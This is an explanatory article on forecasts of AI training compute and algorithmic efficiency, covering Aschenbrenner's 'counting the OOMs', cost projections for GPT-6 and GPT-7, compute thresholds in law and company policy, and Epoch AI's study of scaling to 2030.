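The trend implies that from 2014 to 2023, better pretraining methods improved performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Raw compute grew about a millionfold in that time, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold, or 10.3 orders of magnitude, 6 of which came from raw compute. Ho and colleagues advised caution about this extrapolation because they never observed an efficiency gain of even 10,000x in their data. They also estimated that the move to the transformer alone improved efficiency 7.2x (confidence interval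 3.3x to 45.7x), equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

The estimate covers only pretraining, and the word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading because the formula does not separate better methods from better training text. Compute and methods also improved together, so their effects are hard to separate. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, one of the paper's two lead authors, called this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. With updated data, the central estimate is still 3x a year, but the 95% interval is now 1.5x to 64x.

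### The higher estimates of late 2025

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, arrived at 6x a year. It starts from a model's overall capability on benchmarks and assumes that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the return on compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share methods and data. Only three families had enough results (LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each), and their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. At a fixed capability, the natural logarithm of the required compute therefore fell by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77 a year, and e^1.77 is about 6.

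The estimates vary widely by model family. Llama 2 gives 4x a year, the first LLaMA family 5x and Llama 3.1 20x. Including statistical error, the range is 1x to 50x. Capability seems to have increased less with compute in the Llama 3.1 family, so if that family's value of k is used, better methods must account for more of the progress. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it.

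Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, found much faster progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with the models' scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score level, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute needed to reach a level fell by a median of 16x a year, and by about 60x a year in an average weighted by his confidence in each level.

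Estimates for the separate levels ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year, and some lines were based on only two models. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Scher removed both, and the average fell to 44x while the median stayed at 16x. The reader withdrew that claim but still considered the method unreliable, because its results varied so much and depended on choices that shouldn't matter. Scher expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

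Scher was measuring catch-up, which is how fast the training compute needed for an already achieved ability falls. Developers catching up can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation helps much less in building the most capable model yet, because no better teacher exists. Forecasts of the next GPT therefore need the gain from better methods at the frontier. This is difficult to measure directly because it would require knowing how well the methods of 2012, for example, would have worked with today's compute.

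The table gives the central estimates in orders of magnitude. It includes Anson Ho's personal guess for all training, including post-training, which he said might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Orders of magnitude per year | Over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 3x | 1.5x to 64x | 0.48 | 1.9 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6x | 1x to 50x | 0.78 | 3.1 |
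| Anson Ho's guess, all training | 10x | 2x to 50x | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Scher, median catch-up rate | 16x | 2x to 200x (his overall view) | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Scher, weighted catch-up rate | 60x | 2x to 200x (his overall view) | 1.8 | 7.1 |

Over four years, a gain of 3x a year multiplies effective compute by 81, and a gain of 6x a year multiplies it by 1,296. If raw compute also grows by 5x a year, it adds 2.8 orders of magnitude, for a total of 4.7 with the 3x gain and 5.9 with the 6x gain. The choice between two published central estimates therefore changes the forecast by a factor of 16, even if forecasters agree about chips and budgets.

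Forecasters still use this arithmetic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives yearly growth of about 5x for training compute and 2x to 6x for algorithmic efficiency, for a combined 10x to 30x a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites 4x for compute and an estimate of 6x for algorithms, but uses a combined 10x a year, or one order of magnitude, which it calls conservative. It takes the method from Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay made it popular.

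### Aschenbrenner's count

Aschenbrenner published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, soon after leaving OpenAI. Its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, estimates how much effective compute separated GPT-2 from GPT-4, projects a similar increase by the end of 2027, and discusses what that increase would bring. He abbreviated "orders of magnitude" to OOMs and called the exercise "counting the OOMs".

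| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |
| "Unhobbling" (not in the total) | From base model to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

For compute, he used Epoch AI's estimates at the time, which were about 4e21 FLOP for GPT-2 and 8e24 to 4e25 for GPT-4. He summarized the increase as 3,000x to 10,000x.

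For algorithms, he took a long-run rate of about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year from Epoch AI's work on images and text. Four years at that rate would give 2 orders of magnitude, but he thought the real figure might be lower because GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2, and GPT-4's pretraining had finished in 2022, which left only about two years for new methods. He also had some direct evidence of gains, since Chinchilla's findings on data were worth at least 3x, and GPT-4 cost users about as much per token at launch as GPT-3 had, despite being far more capable.

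The projection adds 0.5 orders of magnitude a year for compute and 0.5 for algorithms. Over the 4.8 years from March 2023 to the end of 2027, that adds up to 4.8 orders of magnitude, close to his best guess of five, or 100,000 times GPT-4's effective compute. He considered two more orders of magnitude of raw compute very likely, on a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, and three plausible, on one costing $100 billion or more.

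"Unhobbling" was his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, turned base models into chatbots. In OpenAI's tests, people liked the answers of a small model trained this way as much as those of a model more than 100 times its size that was not. Letting a model reason step by step improved its results on maths problems by as much as a more than tenfold increase in effective compute would. Tools, longer inputs and software that organises a task into steps also helped. On a set of tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, GPT-4's success rate rose from 5% for the base model to 20% at release and nearly 40% by mid-2024.

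Aschenbrenner judged these gains to be roughly as large as the others but left them out of the total because they are hard to express as compute. He expected the biggest future gain to come from letting models think for longer. A 2021 study of the board game Hex had found that 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute during play could replace one order of magnitude of training compute. If language models behaved similarly, he reasoned, a model that could work on a problem for months instead of minutes might gain the equivalent of three orders of magnitude of pretraining. He was right about the direction, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months later.

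To illustrate the jumps, he compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He predicted that a second jump of the same size, plus unhobbling, would lead to something like an expert colleague. He found it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He also wrote that the error bars were large and progress could stall if developers ran out of training text and found no substitute.

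### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Adding a fixed 0.5 orders of magnitude a year for algorithms assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute on small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it fails for the most important improvements.

The researchers took a small modern transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version, then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than 2x. They also trained transformers and LSTMs, the main type of language network before the transformer, at a range of sizes. The transformer's compute advantage grew with scale, from 7.9x at a fairly high loss to 29x at a lower one.

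Extending these curves to 1.3e22 FLOP, the typical compute of a notable model in 2023, gave the early transformer a 352x advantage over the LSTM. Chinchilla's better balance of parameters and data contributed another 3.7x, and improvements that work equally well at any scale contributed 2.6x. The three factors multiply to about 3,360x. The first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in orders of magnitude. On a small run of about 1e16 FLOP, all the progress since 2012 might be worth only about 20x.

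The rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose developers train mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute every year. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage increases with scale, but their gain over ordinary transformers stays at about 2x.

If this account is right, part of Aschenbrenner's algorithmic gain depends on growing compute, and a pause in compute growth would slow that gain too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the extreme case, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them, so capability eventually stops growing if compute does.

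The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Anson Ho noted in his Epoch AI essay that the results extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* quotes a total of 6,930x for the same work, twice the current figure and probably from an earlier version. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, which may be the larger source of progress. Ho supports this view by noting that capabilities had recently kept improving without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that more easily than methods whose benefits depend on scale.

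The objection is less serious for Aschenbrenner's own forecast than it looks, because he assumed that compute would keep growing. If it did, frontier models would still benefit from gains that require scale. His figures are a poor guide to what would happen if spending stopped, or to what a small laboratory could do with the same methods.

### Double counting and unlike quantities

A related complaint is that compute and algorithms are not separate causes. A comment on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that researchers find new methods through trial and error, which takes compute, and that most of the clever ideas would never have appeared if compute had stayed expensive. In that case, some of the progress in the algorithms row is due to more compute. This doesn't affect the sum if both trends continue, but it matters for estimating what compute or talent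 alone would achieve.

Multiplying the gains from separate improvements can overstate their combined effect, even when each measurement is accurate. Gundlach and colleagues measured individual improvements over the LSTM whose gains multiply to 21.7x, but a model with all of the improvements gained only 7.9x. The overestimate is 0.44 orders of magnitude, or nearly a year of algorithmic progress at Aschenbrenner's rate.

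Aschenbrenner avoided one form of double counting by keeping unhobbling out of his total. Someone who updates his table with the newer estimates could easily reintroduce that double counting. The 6x in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* comes from the scores of finished models, so it already includes some post-training gains. Adding unhobbling would count those gains again.

The count also mixes evidence about the cost of running models with evidence about the cost of training them. As evidence of algorithmic progress, Aschenbrenner cited a nearly 1,000x fall, in under two years, in the cost of getting about half the problems right on MATH. This is the cost of running a model, which he acknowledged might not match the cost of training one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) separates the two. Cheaper running means less compute for the same ability, while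 cheaper training lets a developer build a more capable model with the same compute, so only cheaper training belongs in a forecast of what the next model can do.

In practice the two rates may be similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates: Epoch AI's halving time of 8 months, a guess of about 4x a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure of about 3x a year based on the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. All three correspond to halving times of 6 to 8 months. That makes Aschenbrenner's 0.5 a reasonable middle value for 2024, though the higher estimates of late 2025 suggest it may be too low for all training combined.

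Even correctly measured gains do not always multiply. If better data cuts the compute needed for programming tenfold in one year, and new methods do the same for mathematics in the next, combining the two in a single effective-compute figure gives a 100-fold gain, even though the model has not become 100 times more efficient at either.

### School ages as a scale

The comparison with schoolchildren made the forecast more memorable than the arithmetic did, but it is the weakest step in the argument. Each order of magnitude is the same tenfold increase in compute, but nobody has shown that the gap between a preschooler and a high-school student equals the gap between a high-school student and an expert. Aschenbrenner had only three models to place on the scale, and he placed them by impression.

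The ages also suggest that a model is about equally capable across skills. GPT-4 beat most high-school students on their exams, but it couldn't remember last week's conversation or work through a project for a day, as many teenagers can. Aschenbrenner called the comparison "difficult and flawed" and blamed most of the gaps on hobbling. That explanation is convenient, because any failure can count as a missing tool instead of a missing ability. But it was partly right, because models improved a great deal once they could reason at length and use tools.

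*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the same difficulty with a more careful scale. It suggests measuring progress in jumps the size of the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which many people have experienced for themselves, but the scale doesn't show which tasks a model two such jumps ahead could do. For a more concrete measure, the paper relates its scores to the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete, and finds a fairly close relation (R² of 0.85).

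### The forecast after one year

A check of Aschenbrenner's figures against public data up to June 2025 found that most of them were roughly on track. The check started his trend line for raw compute at GPT-4's estimated 2.1e25 FLOP and raised it by half an order of magnitude a year. xAI's Grok 3 was about a third of an order of magnitude above the line, while recent OpenAI and Anthropic models were roughly 0.2 to 0.5 orders of magnitude below it. Claude Opus 4, for example, was 0.24 below, based on a speculative estimate of 1.5e26 FLOP. Investment, chip production and electricity use matched his projections. The largest known clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 chips instead of the projected 300,000, and AI revenue was several months behind.

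The result for algorithms is weaker than it appears. The check multiplied published gains from better training procedures, mixture-of-experts designs and data to get a total gain of 3.5x to 10x since GPT-4, which it reported as 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. That rate assumes the gains took 15 months, but GPT-4 had been out for 27. Over 27 months, they come to 0.24 to 0.44 a year, slightly below Aschenbrenner's 0.5. One reader also warned that many training procedures are said to offer large savings but few developers adopt them. For unhobbling, the check estimated 0.56 a year, with a range of 0.2 to 0.9, using a conversion from test scores to compute that it described as unrigorous.

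As of June 2025, public data could neither confirm nor refute the forecast that algorithmic efficiency would improve by half an order of magnitude a year. The parts of the forecast that could be checked were therefore mainly about spending and hardware, and those held up well.

### Compute thresholds in law and company policy

Governments used raw compute to single out the most capable models. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and gives its developer extra duties such as safety testing and incident reporting. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice that much. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about five times the estimate for GPT-4.

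The EU threshold has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission can change it. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, uses the same figure of 10^26 and includes compute from later fine-tuning.

As methods improve, a model just below a fixed compute threshold can do more each year, so the threshold misses more of the models that would have worried lawmakers when they set it. If efficiency improves by 3x a year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP needs only 1.2 × 10^23 four years later, or 7.7 × 10^21 at 6x a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of 3x to 60x a year and concludes that governments would have to keep lowering a raw-compute threshold, until dangerous models might need so little compute that nobody could monitor it. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that this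 could happen more slowly, because the largest savings may not carry over to small runs.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used effective compute to decide when to test models. The first version, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to test for dangerous abilities each time effective compute grew by 4x during training. The October 2024 version required a full assessment when a model had 4x the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. According to Anson Ho's Epoch AI essay, the policy informally estimated that post-training adds 3x a year but gave no reasoning.

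A factor of 4 is 0.6 orders of magnitude. If raw compute grows 5x a year, it increases by that factor in about ten months. If efficiency also grows 3x a year, effective compute does so in about six. The effective-compute rule therefore requires earlier tests when methods improve, whereas a rule based on raw FLOP does not.

Outsiders can't easily check effective compute. A regulator can estimate raw compute from chips and running time, but estimating effective compute requires a comparison with how the developer's earlier models scaled. Two assessors who assumed efficiency gains of 3x and 60x a year would differ by a factor of 400 after two years. That gap is tolerable when a company is deciding when to run its own tests, but much less tolerable in a law that has to treat competing developers alike. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

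## What GPT-5, GPT-6 and GPT-7 were expected to require (2024)

By 2024, forecasters were using the names of unreleased models to refer to levels of scale. "GPT-6" could mean whatever OpenAI eventually sold under that name, or any model two generations beyond GPT-4. Estimates of GPT-6's cost ranged from $6 billion to $360 billion, mostly because forecasters disagreed about how to define a generation and which costs to include.

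### The hundredfold rule

The most common definition is that each whole-number GPT takes about 100 times more training compute than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) states this rule in a note and names GPT-5 as the exception. The rule comes from the three steps between GPT-1 and GPT-4, which were 2.02, 2.21 and 1.83 orders of magnitude by Epoch AI's totals and average 2.02, or about 105x. Starting from GPT-4's estimated 2.1e25 FLOP, the rule gives 2.1e27 FLOP for GPT-5, 2.1e29 for GPT-6 and 2.1e31 for GPT-7.

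Three steps are weak support for a rule. If steps vary randomly around a fixed average, with normally distributed errors, these three give a 90% prediction interval for the next step of 1.4 to 2.7 orders of magnitude, or about 24x to 460x. That interval ignores uncertainty in the compute totals. The average step depends only on the totals for GPT-1 and GPT-4, both of which are uncertain, because the totals for the models in between cancel out. Using OpenAI's own figure for GPT-1 lowers the average step to 1.80 orders of magnitude, or 63x.

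The steps also varied in duration, taking 8, 15 and 34 months. OpenAI decides which model gets the next number, so the size of a step depends partly on marketing.

Under the rule, the date of each generation depends on how fast training compute grows. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says that a hundredfold larger model every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considers unrealistic. He thinks one every three years might be feasible, with roughly fivefold growth each year. If training compute grows 4x to 5x a year from GPT-4's release, a GPT-5-sized run would come in the first half of 2026 or just after, a GPT-6-sized run around 2029, and a GPT-7-sized run in about 2032 or 2033.

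### Alexander's projection from past costs

In February 2024, after reports that Sam Altman wanted to raise $7 trillion, the blogger Scott Alexander worked out why an AI company might need so much money. He put training costs at roughly $40,000 for GPT-2, $4 million for GPT-3 and $100 million for GPT-4. He used $2.5 billion for GPT-5, from an estimate he called extremely unreliable. These figures increase by 100x, 25x and 25x from one model to the next. He settled on 30x per generation, which gives $75 billion for GPT-6 and just over $2 trillion for GPT-7.

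The GPT-7 figure is sensitive to that choice. Using the geometric mean of the three steps, 40x, would raise it to $4 trillion, and using 25x would lower it to $1.6 trillion.

Alexander then applied the same 30x increase per generation to computers and electricity. He estimated that training GPT-4 over six months had taken about 1/2,000 of the world's computing capacity, so GPT-5 would need 1/70 of that capacity, GPT-6 half of it and GPT-7 fifteen times all of it. But capacity was growing about tenfold every five years, and algorithms were improving too. After allowing for both, he estimated that GPT-6 would need about 10% of the world's capacity and that GPT-7 might need all of it, although at one point in the same calculation he got a third for GPT-7. GPT-6 would need 10 GW of electricity for six months, about half the output of China's Three Gorges Dam, and GPT-7 would need the output of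 fifteen such dams.

In this part of the calculation, Alexander treats a 30-fold increase in cost as a 30-fold increase in compute. Compute grows faster than cost because a dollar buys more of it every year. He therefore estimates that GPT-6 would use only 900 times GPT-4's compute (30 × 30), whereas a hundredfold increase per generation gives 10,000 times. His electricity figures are too high because he assumes that chips never become more efficient.

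Alexander assumed that each generation would need about 5.5x as much training data as the last. Compute was to grow 30x per generation, and Chinchilla's results imply that data should grow with the square root of compute. GPT-4 had reportedly used 6 to 13 trillion tokens, so GPT-5 would need about 50 trillion, GPT-6 hundreds of trillions and GPT-7 quadrillions. Alexander thought money could buy enough chips and power, but that solving the shortage of text might take a breakthrough.

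He did not predict that anyone would build these models on schedule. He compared their development to an epidemic, which spreads only if each case causes more than one other. Each generation has to attract enough investment to fund the next or make the next one cheaper. If GPT-5 was only a small improvement, he expected that nobody would spend $75 billion on GPT-6 and that larger models would arrive over decades as chip factories caught up.

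### Todd's projection from effective compute

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated much lower costs because he defined a generation by effective compute, which multiplies a model's training compute by an efficiency gain of about 3x a year. GPT-3 had 325 times the effective compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 had 948 times that of GPT-3. The geometric mean of the two steps is about 555x, which he rounded to 500x.

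He then projected three trends from GPT-4's release in 2023: 4x a year for training compute, 3x for algorithms and 2.75x for spending. Effective compute therefore grows 12x a year, and a 500-fold increase takes two and a half years. GPT-6 arrives in 2028 and GPT-7 in about 2031. Todd put GPT-4's training cost at $40 million, so

cost of GPT-6 = $40 million × 2.75^5 ≈ $6.3 billion

cost of GPT-7 = $40 million × 2.75^8 ≈ $131 billion

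The table sets his assumptions beside Alexander's.

| | Hundredfold rule | Alexander | Todd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute per generation | 100x | 30x | 32x |
| Algorithmic gain per generation | Not counted | Small allowance | 16x |
| Cost per generation | Not specified | 30x | 12.5x |
| Cost of GPT-4 | Not specified | $100 million | $40 million |
| GPT-6's training compute relative to GPT-4 | 10,000x | 900x | 1,000x |
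| Cost of GPT-6 | Not specified | $75 billion | $6 billion |
| Cost of GPT-7 | Not specified | $2 trillion | $130 billion |

Alexander's GPT-6 costs about twelve times as much as Todd's, although the two use almost the same amount of raw compute. Alexander's cost estimate for GPT-4 is 2.5 times Todd's. His costs then grow 750-fold over the next two generations, against 157-fold for Todd, which accounts for the remaining factor of 4.8. Todd assumed that a dollar would buy about 1.45 times more compute each year, while Alexander extended past increases in cost and did not account for cheaper chips in his dollar figures.

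Todd's calculations also include a table in which each generation takes about 70 times more raw compute than the last. In that table, GPT-6 costs $20 billion and GPT-7 costs $200 billion, so Todd's own estimates for GPT-6 differ by a factor of three.

One critic replied that GPT-6 ought to mean 10,000 times GPT-4's raw compute, or 2e29 FLOP. Training such a model in four months in 2028 would take about 30,000 racks of Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra systems, which at roughly $12 million each would cost $360 billion. This is nearly 60 times Todd's figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because the critic priced a whole cluster, which its owner could use for years afterwards. If the cluster lasted four years, a four-month run would use up a twelfth of its value, or $30 billion. Todd's GPT-6 would need a tenth of the compute, so its share would be $3 billion, less than he had estimated.

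The same critic doubted that algorithmic progress of 3x a year would hold over many orders of magnitude, since many improvements work only at a certain scale or for certain abilities, and suggested that about 1.5x a year might. If a generation still means 500x, the lower rate delays Todd's GPT-6 to about 2030 and raises its cost to some $45 billion. The change is much smaller if the forecaster also applies 1.5x to the past, because each earlier generation then shrinks to about 160x, and GPT-6 arrives in late 2028 for about $13 billion.

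### What companies said about the next model

In 2024, executives at OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, also described the next model in multiples. The table converts their remarks into orders of magnitude, assuming they meant compute.

| Speaker | Date | Description | Orders of magnitude | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Scott, Microsoft | May | A whale, after a shark for GPT-3 and an orca for GPT-4 | 0.1 to 1.5 | Which property of the animals to compare |
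| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | June | Two orders of magnitude more computation for "GPT-6 scale models" | 2, for GPT-6 | The starting model |
| Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft | August | At least 20 times bigger | 1.3 | Whether "bigger" meant parameters or compute |
| Tadao Nagasaki, OpenAI Japan | September | Nearly 100 times | 2 | What would increase 100 times |
| Sarah Friar, OpenAI | October | An order of magnitude bigger | 1 | Whether "bigger" meant parameters or compute |

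Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made the animal comparison at the company's Build conference. A large whale weighs about 30 times as much as an orca, but its brain is only about 1.4 times as heavy. The earlier step from shark to orca does not show which measure he meant, because an orca weighs about ten times as much as a shark, whereas GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3.

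Suleyman, who ran Microsoft's consumer AI division, was explaining when models would be able to act reliably on a user's behalf. His remark implies one order of magnitude per generation, rather than the two implied by the hundredfold rule. Friar's description of GPT-5 is consistent with his remark.

Nagasaki's claim attracted the most attention. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s lead Japan exec teases ‘GPT Next’* (2024) quotes an automated translation of a Japanese report, which said a model called GPT Next would "evolve nearly 100 times based on past achievements". His slide dated the "GPT-3 Era" to 2021, the "GPT-4 Era" to 2023 and GPT Next to 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI says "GPT Next" timelines shared by OpenAI officials are just placeholders* (2024) reported the figure as a hundredfold increase in performance. Such an increase has no clear meaning, since a model that scores 86% on an exam can't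 score 100 times higher.

The slide's bar chart showed GPT-3 and GPT-4 close together and GPT Next far above both. A steady hundredfold increase per model can look like a sudden acceleration on a linear scale, because bars of height 1 and 100 are almost invisible beside one of 10,000. OpenAI later told Mashable that "GPT Next" was a placeholder name and that the chart was only illustrative, not its real timeline. The Decoder found this explanation a little naive, because OpenAI and Microsoft staff had shown similar timelines at several events.

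### Epoch AI's study of scaling to 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year until 2030. The largest runs so far had used about 5e25 FLOP. Six more years at that rate would multiply this by 4,096, to about 2e29 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four possible bottlenecks would allow.

| Bottleneck | Estimated supply for one training run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude above GPT-4 |
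|---|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 | 2.7 to 4.2 |
| Power, several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 | 3.0 to 5.0 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 | 3.7 to 5.4 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 | 3.5 to 7.0 |
| Latency | – | 3e30 to 1e32 | 5.2 to 6.7 |

An H100-equivalent is enough chip capacity to match one Nvidia H100.

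Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 MW of power, including cooling and networking. A run of 2e29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much arithmetic per watt by 2030, 8-bit training to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW.

Epoch AI projected 90 GW of data-centre capacity in the United States, with about 30 GW of it for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one run, it would have about 8 GW, though spread over several sites. Power plants seemed affordable, since Epoch AI put the cost of electricity at about 40% of the cost of the chips by 2030. It expected more difficulty with transmission lines, which take about ten years to complete.

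A training run of 2e29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalent chips. If one company could get a fifth of the world's supply, the total would have to reach about 100 million. Epoch AI's median projection of total supply was well above that, leaving 100 million for a single run, enough for 9e29 FLOP, after dividing chips between companies and setting some aside to run existing models. The main constraints were advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory.

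**Data.** At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on D tokens has D/20 parameters, so

training compute = 6 × (D / 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for a training run of roughly 8e28 FLOP. Reaching 2e29 FLOP would take about 820 trillion tokens, more than the indexed web contains. Images and video might add another 400 trillion, on the rough assumption that one image or one second of video is equivalent to 22 tokens. Text written by other models could extend the supply further, but Epoch AI calculated that generating enough of it would about double the compute required, and it left such text out of its estimate.

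Latency sets a minimum duration for a training run. Chips can process many tokens at once in a batch, but the batches must run one after another, and so must the model's layers within each batch. The shortest possible run is therefore the number of batches × the number of layers × the time per layer. For a run of 2e29 FLOP on 820 trillion tokens, with batches of 60 million tokens, an assumed 300 layers, and 400 microseconds per layer (Epoch AI's estimate for a very large cluster), the minimum is 19 days. Latency would hardly restrict such a run, and would become a serious limit only with one or two orders of magnitude more compute.

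Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030, with power as the first limit and chips as the next. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, about the same ratio as between GPT-4 and GPT-2. Under the hundredfold rule, a model trained with that much compute would be GPT-6. Epoch AI suggested that AI might then advance as drastically as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. This inference from compute to ability has the same weakness as Aschenbrenner's school-age comparison.

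The study also left open whether any company would pay for a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI thought that first-year revenue of more than $20 billion from a model like GPT-5 would help convince investors.

### The argument for a slowdown after GPT-5

In 2024, another forecaster gave a 33% probability that growth in the number of training chips would slow sharply right after GPT-5. GPT-4 used an estimated 15,000 to 25,000 chips and 15 to 25 MW, which existing data centres could supply. A GPT-5 with ten times as many chips would need about 250 MW, more than the largest data centre the forecaster knew of. GPT-6 would then need 2.5 million chips and 2.5 GW.

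If a site of that size took four years to build, the number of chips could grow only tenfold in that time, or about 1.8x a year. With chips becoming 1.3x more efficient each year, training compute would grow about 30-fold in four years, nearly one order of magnitude less than the 256-fold growth on Epoch AI's trend.

The argument depended on each model being trained in one place. Commenters pointed out that Google had already trained its Gemini model across several data centres, and the forecaster added a note that the claim was probably wrong. Epoch AI had estimated that even on an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop around the United States, signals would take only about 110 milliseconds to synchronise the sites after each batch. Sending the updates through a single current network switch would take longer, about five seconds per batch, which would limit a run to 3e28 FLOP. With the larger connections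 Epoch AI expected by 2030, the limit would be 3e29 FLOP or more.

### Chips and data centres in 2025 and 2026

Chip production has so far kept up with the 2030 study's assumptions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. The study had assumed that chip production would rise by 30% to 100% a year and that new chips would become 44% faster each year, which together give growth of 1.9x to 2.9x a year. The world total would pass 100 million H100-equivalents in the second half of 2027 if growth continued at 3.3x a year, or in late 2028 if it slowed to 2x.

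The study also correctly identified the bottlenecks. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited production in 2025, rather than the supply of processors. Production has continued to accelerate. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much capacity as in the previous quarter.

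Power use has grown quickly too. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power use of all AI chips sold by January 2026 at over 10 GW. The 2024 study had projected that AI data centres in North America would grow 47% a year, from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. The comparison is only approximate because one figure is global and the other covers North America. OpenAI's capacity tripled from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

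The assumed share for a single company looks too high, at least for OpenAI. The study assumed that the largest training run could use 16% to 40% of the world's chips. Epoch AI later estimated OpenAI's entire capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or around 11% of the 15 million. If a company with that share used 80% of its chips for one run, the world would need about 220 million H100-equivalents for the run to reach 2e29 FLOP. If the world's capacity grew 3.3x a year, it would reach that level in 2028.

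Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month, or about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took. By December 2025, one site could therefore nearly supply 100 times GPT-4's training compute in the same time, which undercuts the prediction that power would stop growth at GPT-5's scale. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to more than double Fairwater Atlanta's capacity by the end of 2026, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to exceed 225 runs a month by the end of 2027.

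A run of 2e29 FLOP lasting nine months needs a site that can do about 1,060 GPT-4-sized runs a month. The Wisconsin site would have about a fifth of that capacity. Capacity at the largest site is on course to grow about 3x a year between the Atlanta and Wisconsin sites. At that rate, a single site would be large enough by mid-2029. Lee's figures are for 16-bit arithmetic, so with 8-bit training a site would be large enough more than half a year earlier.

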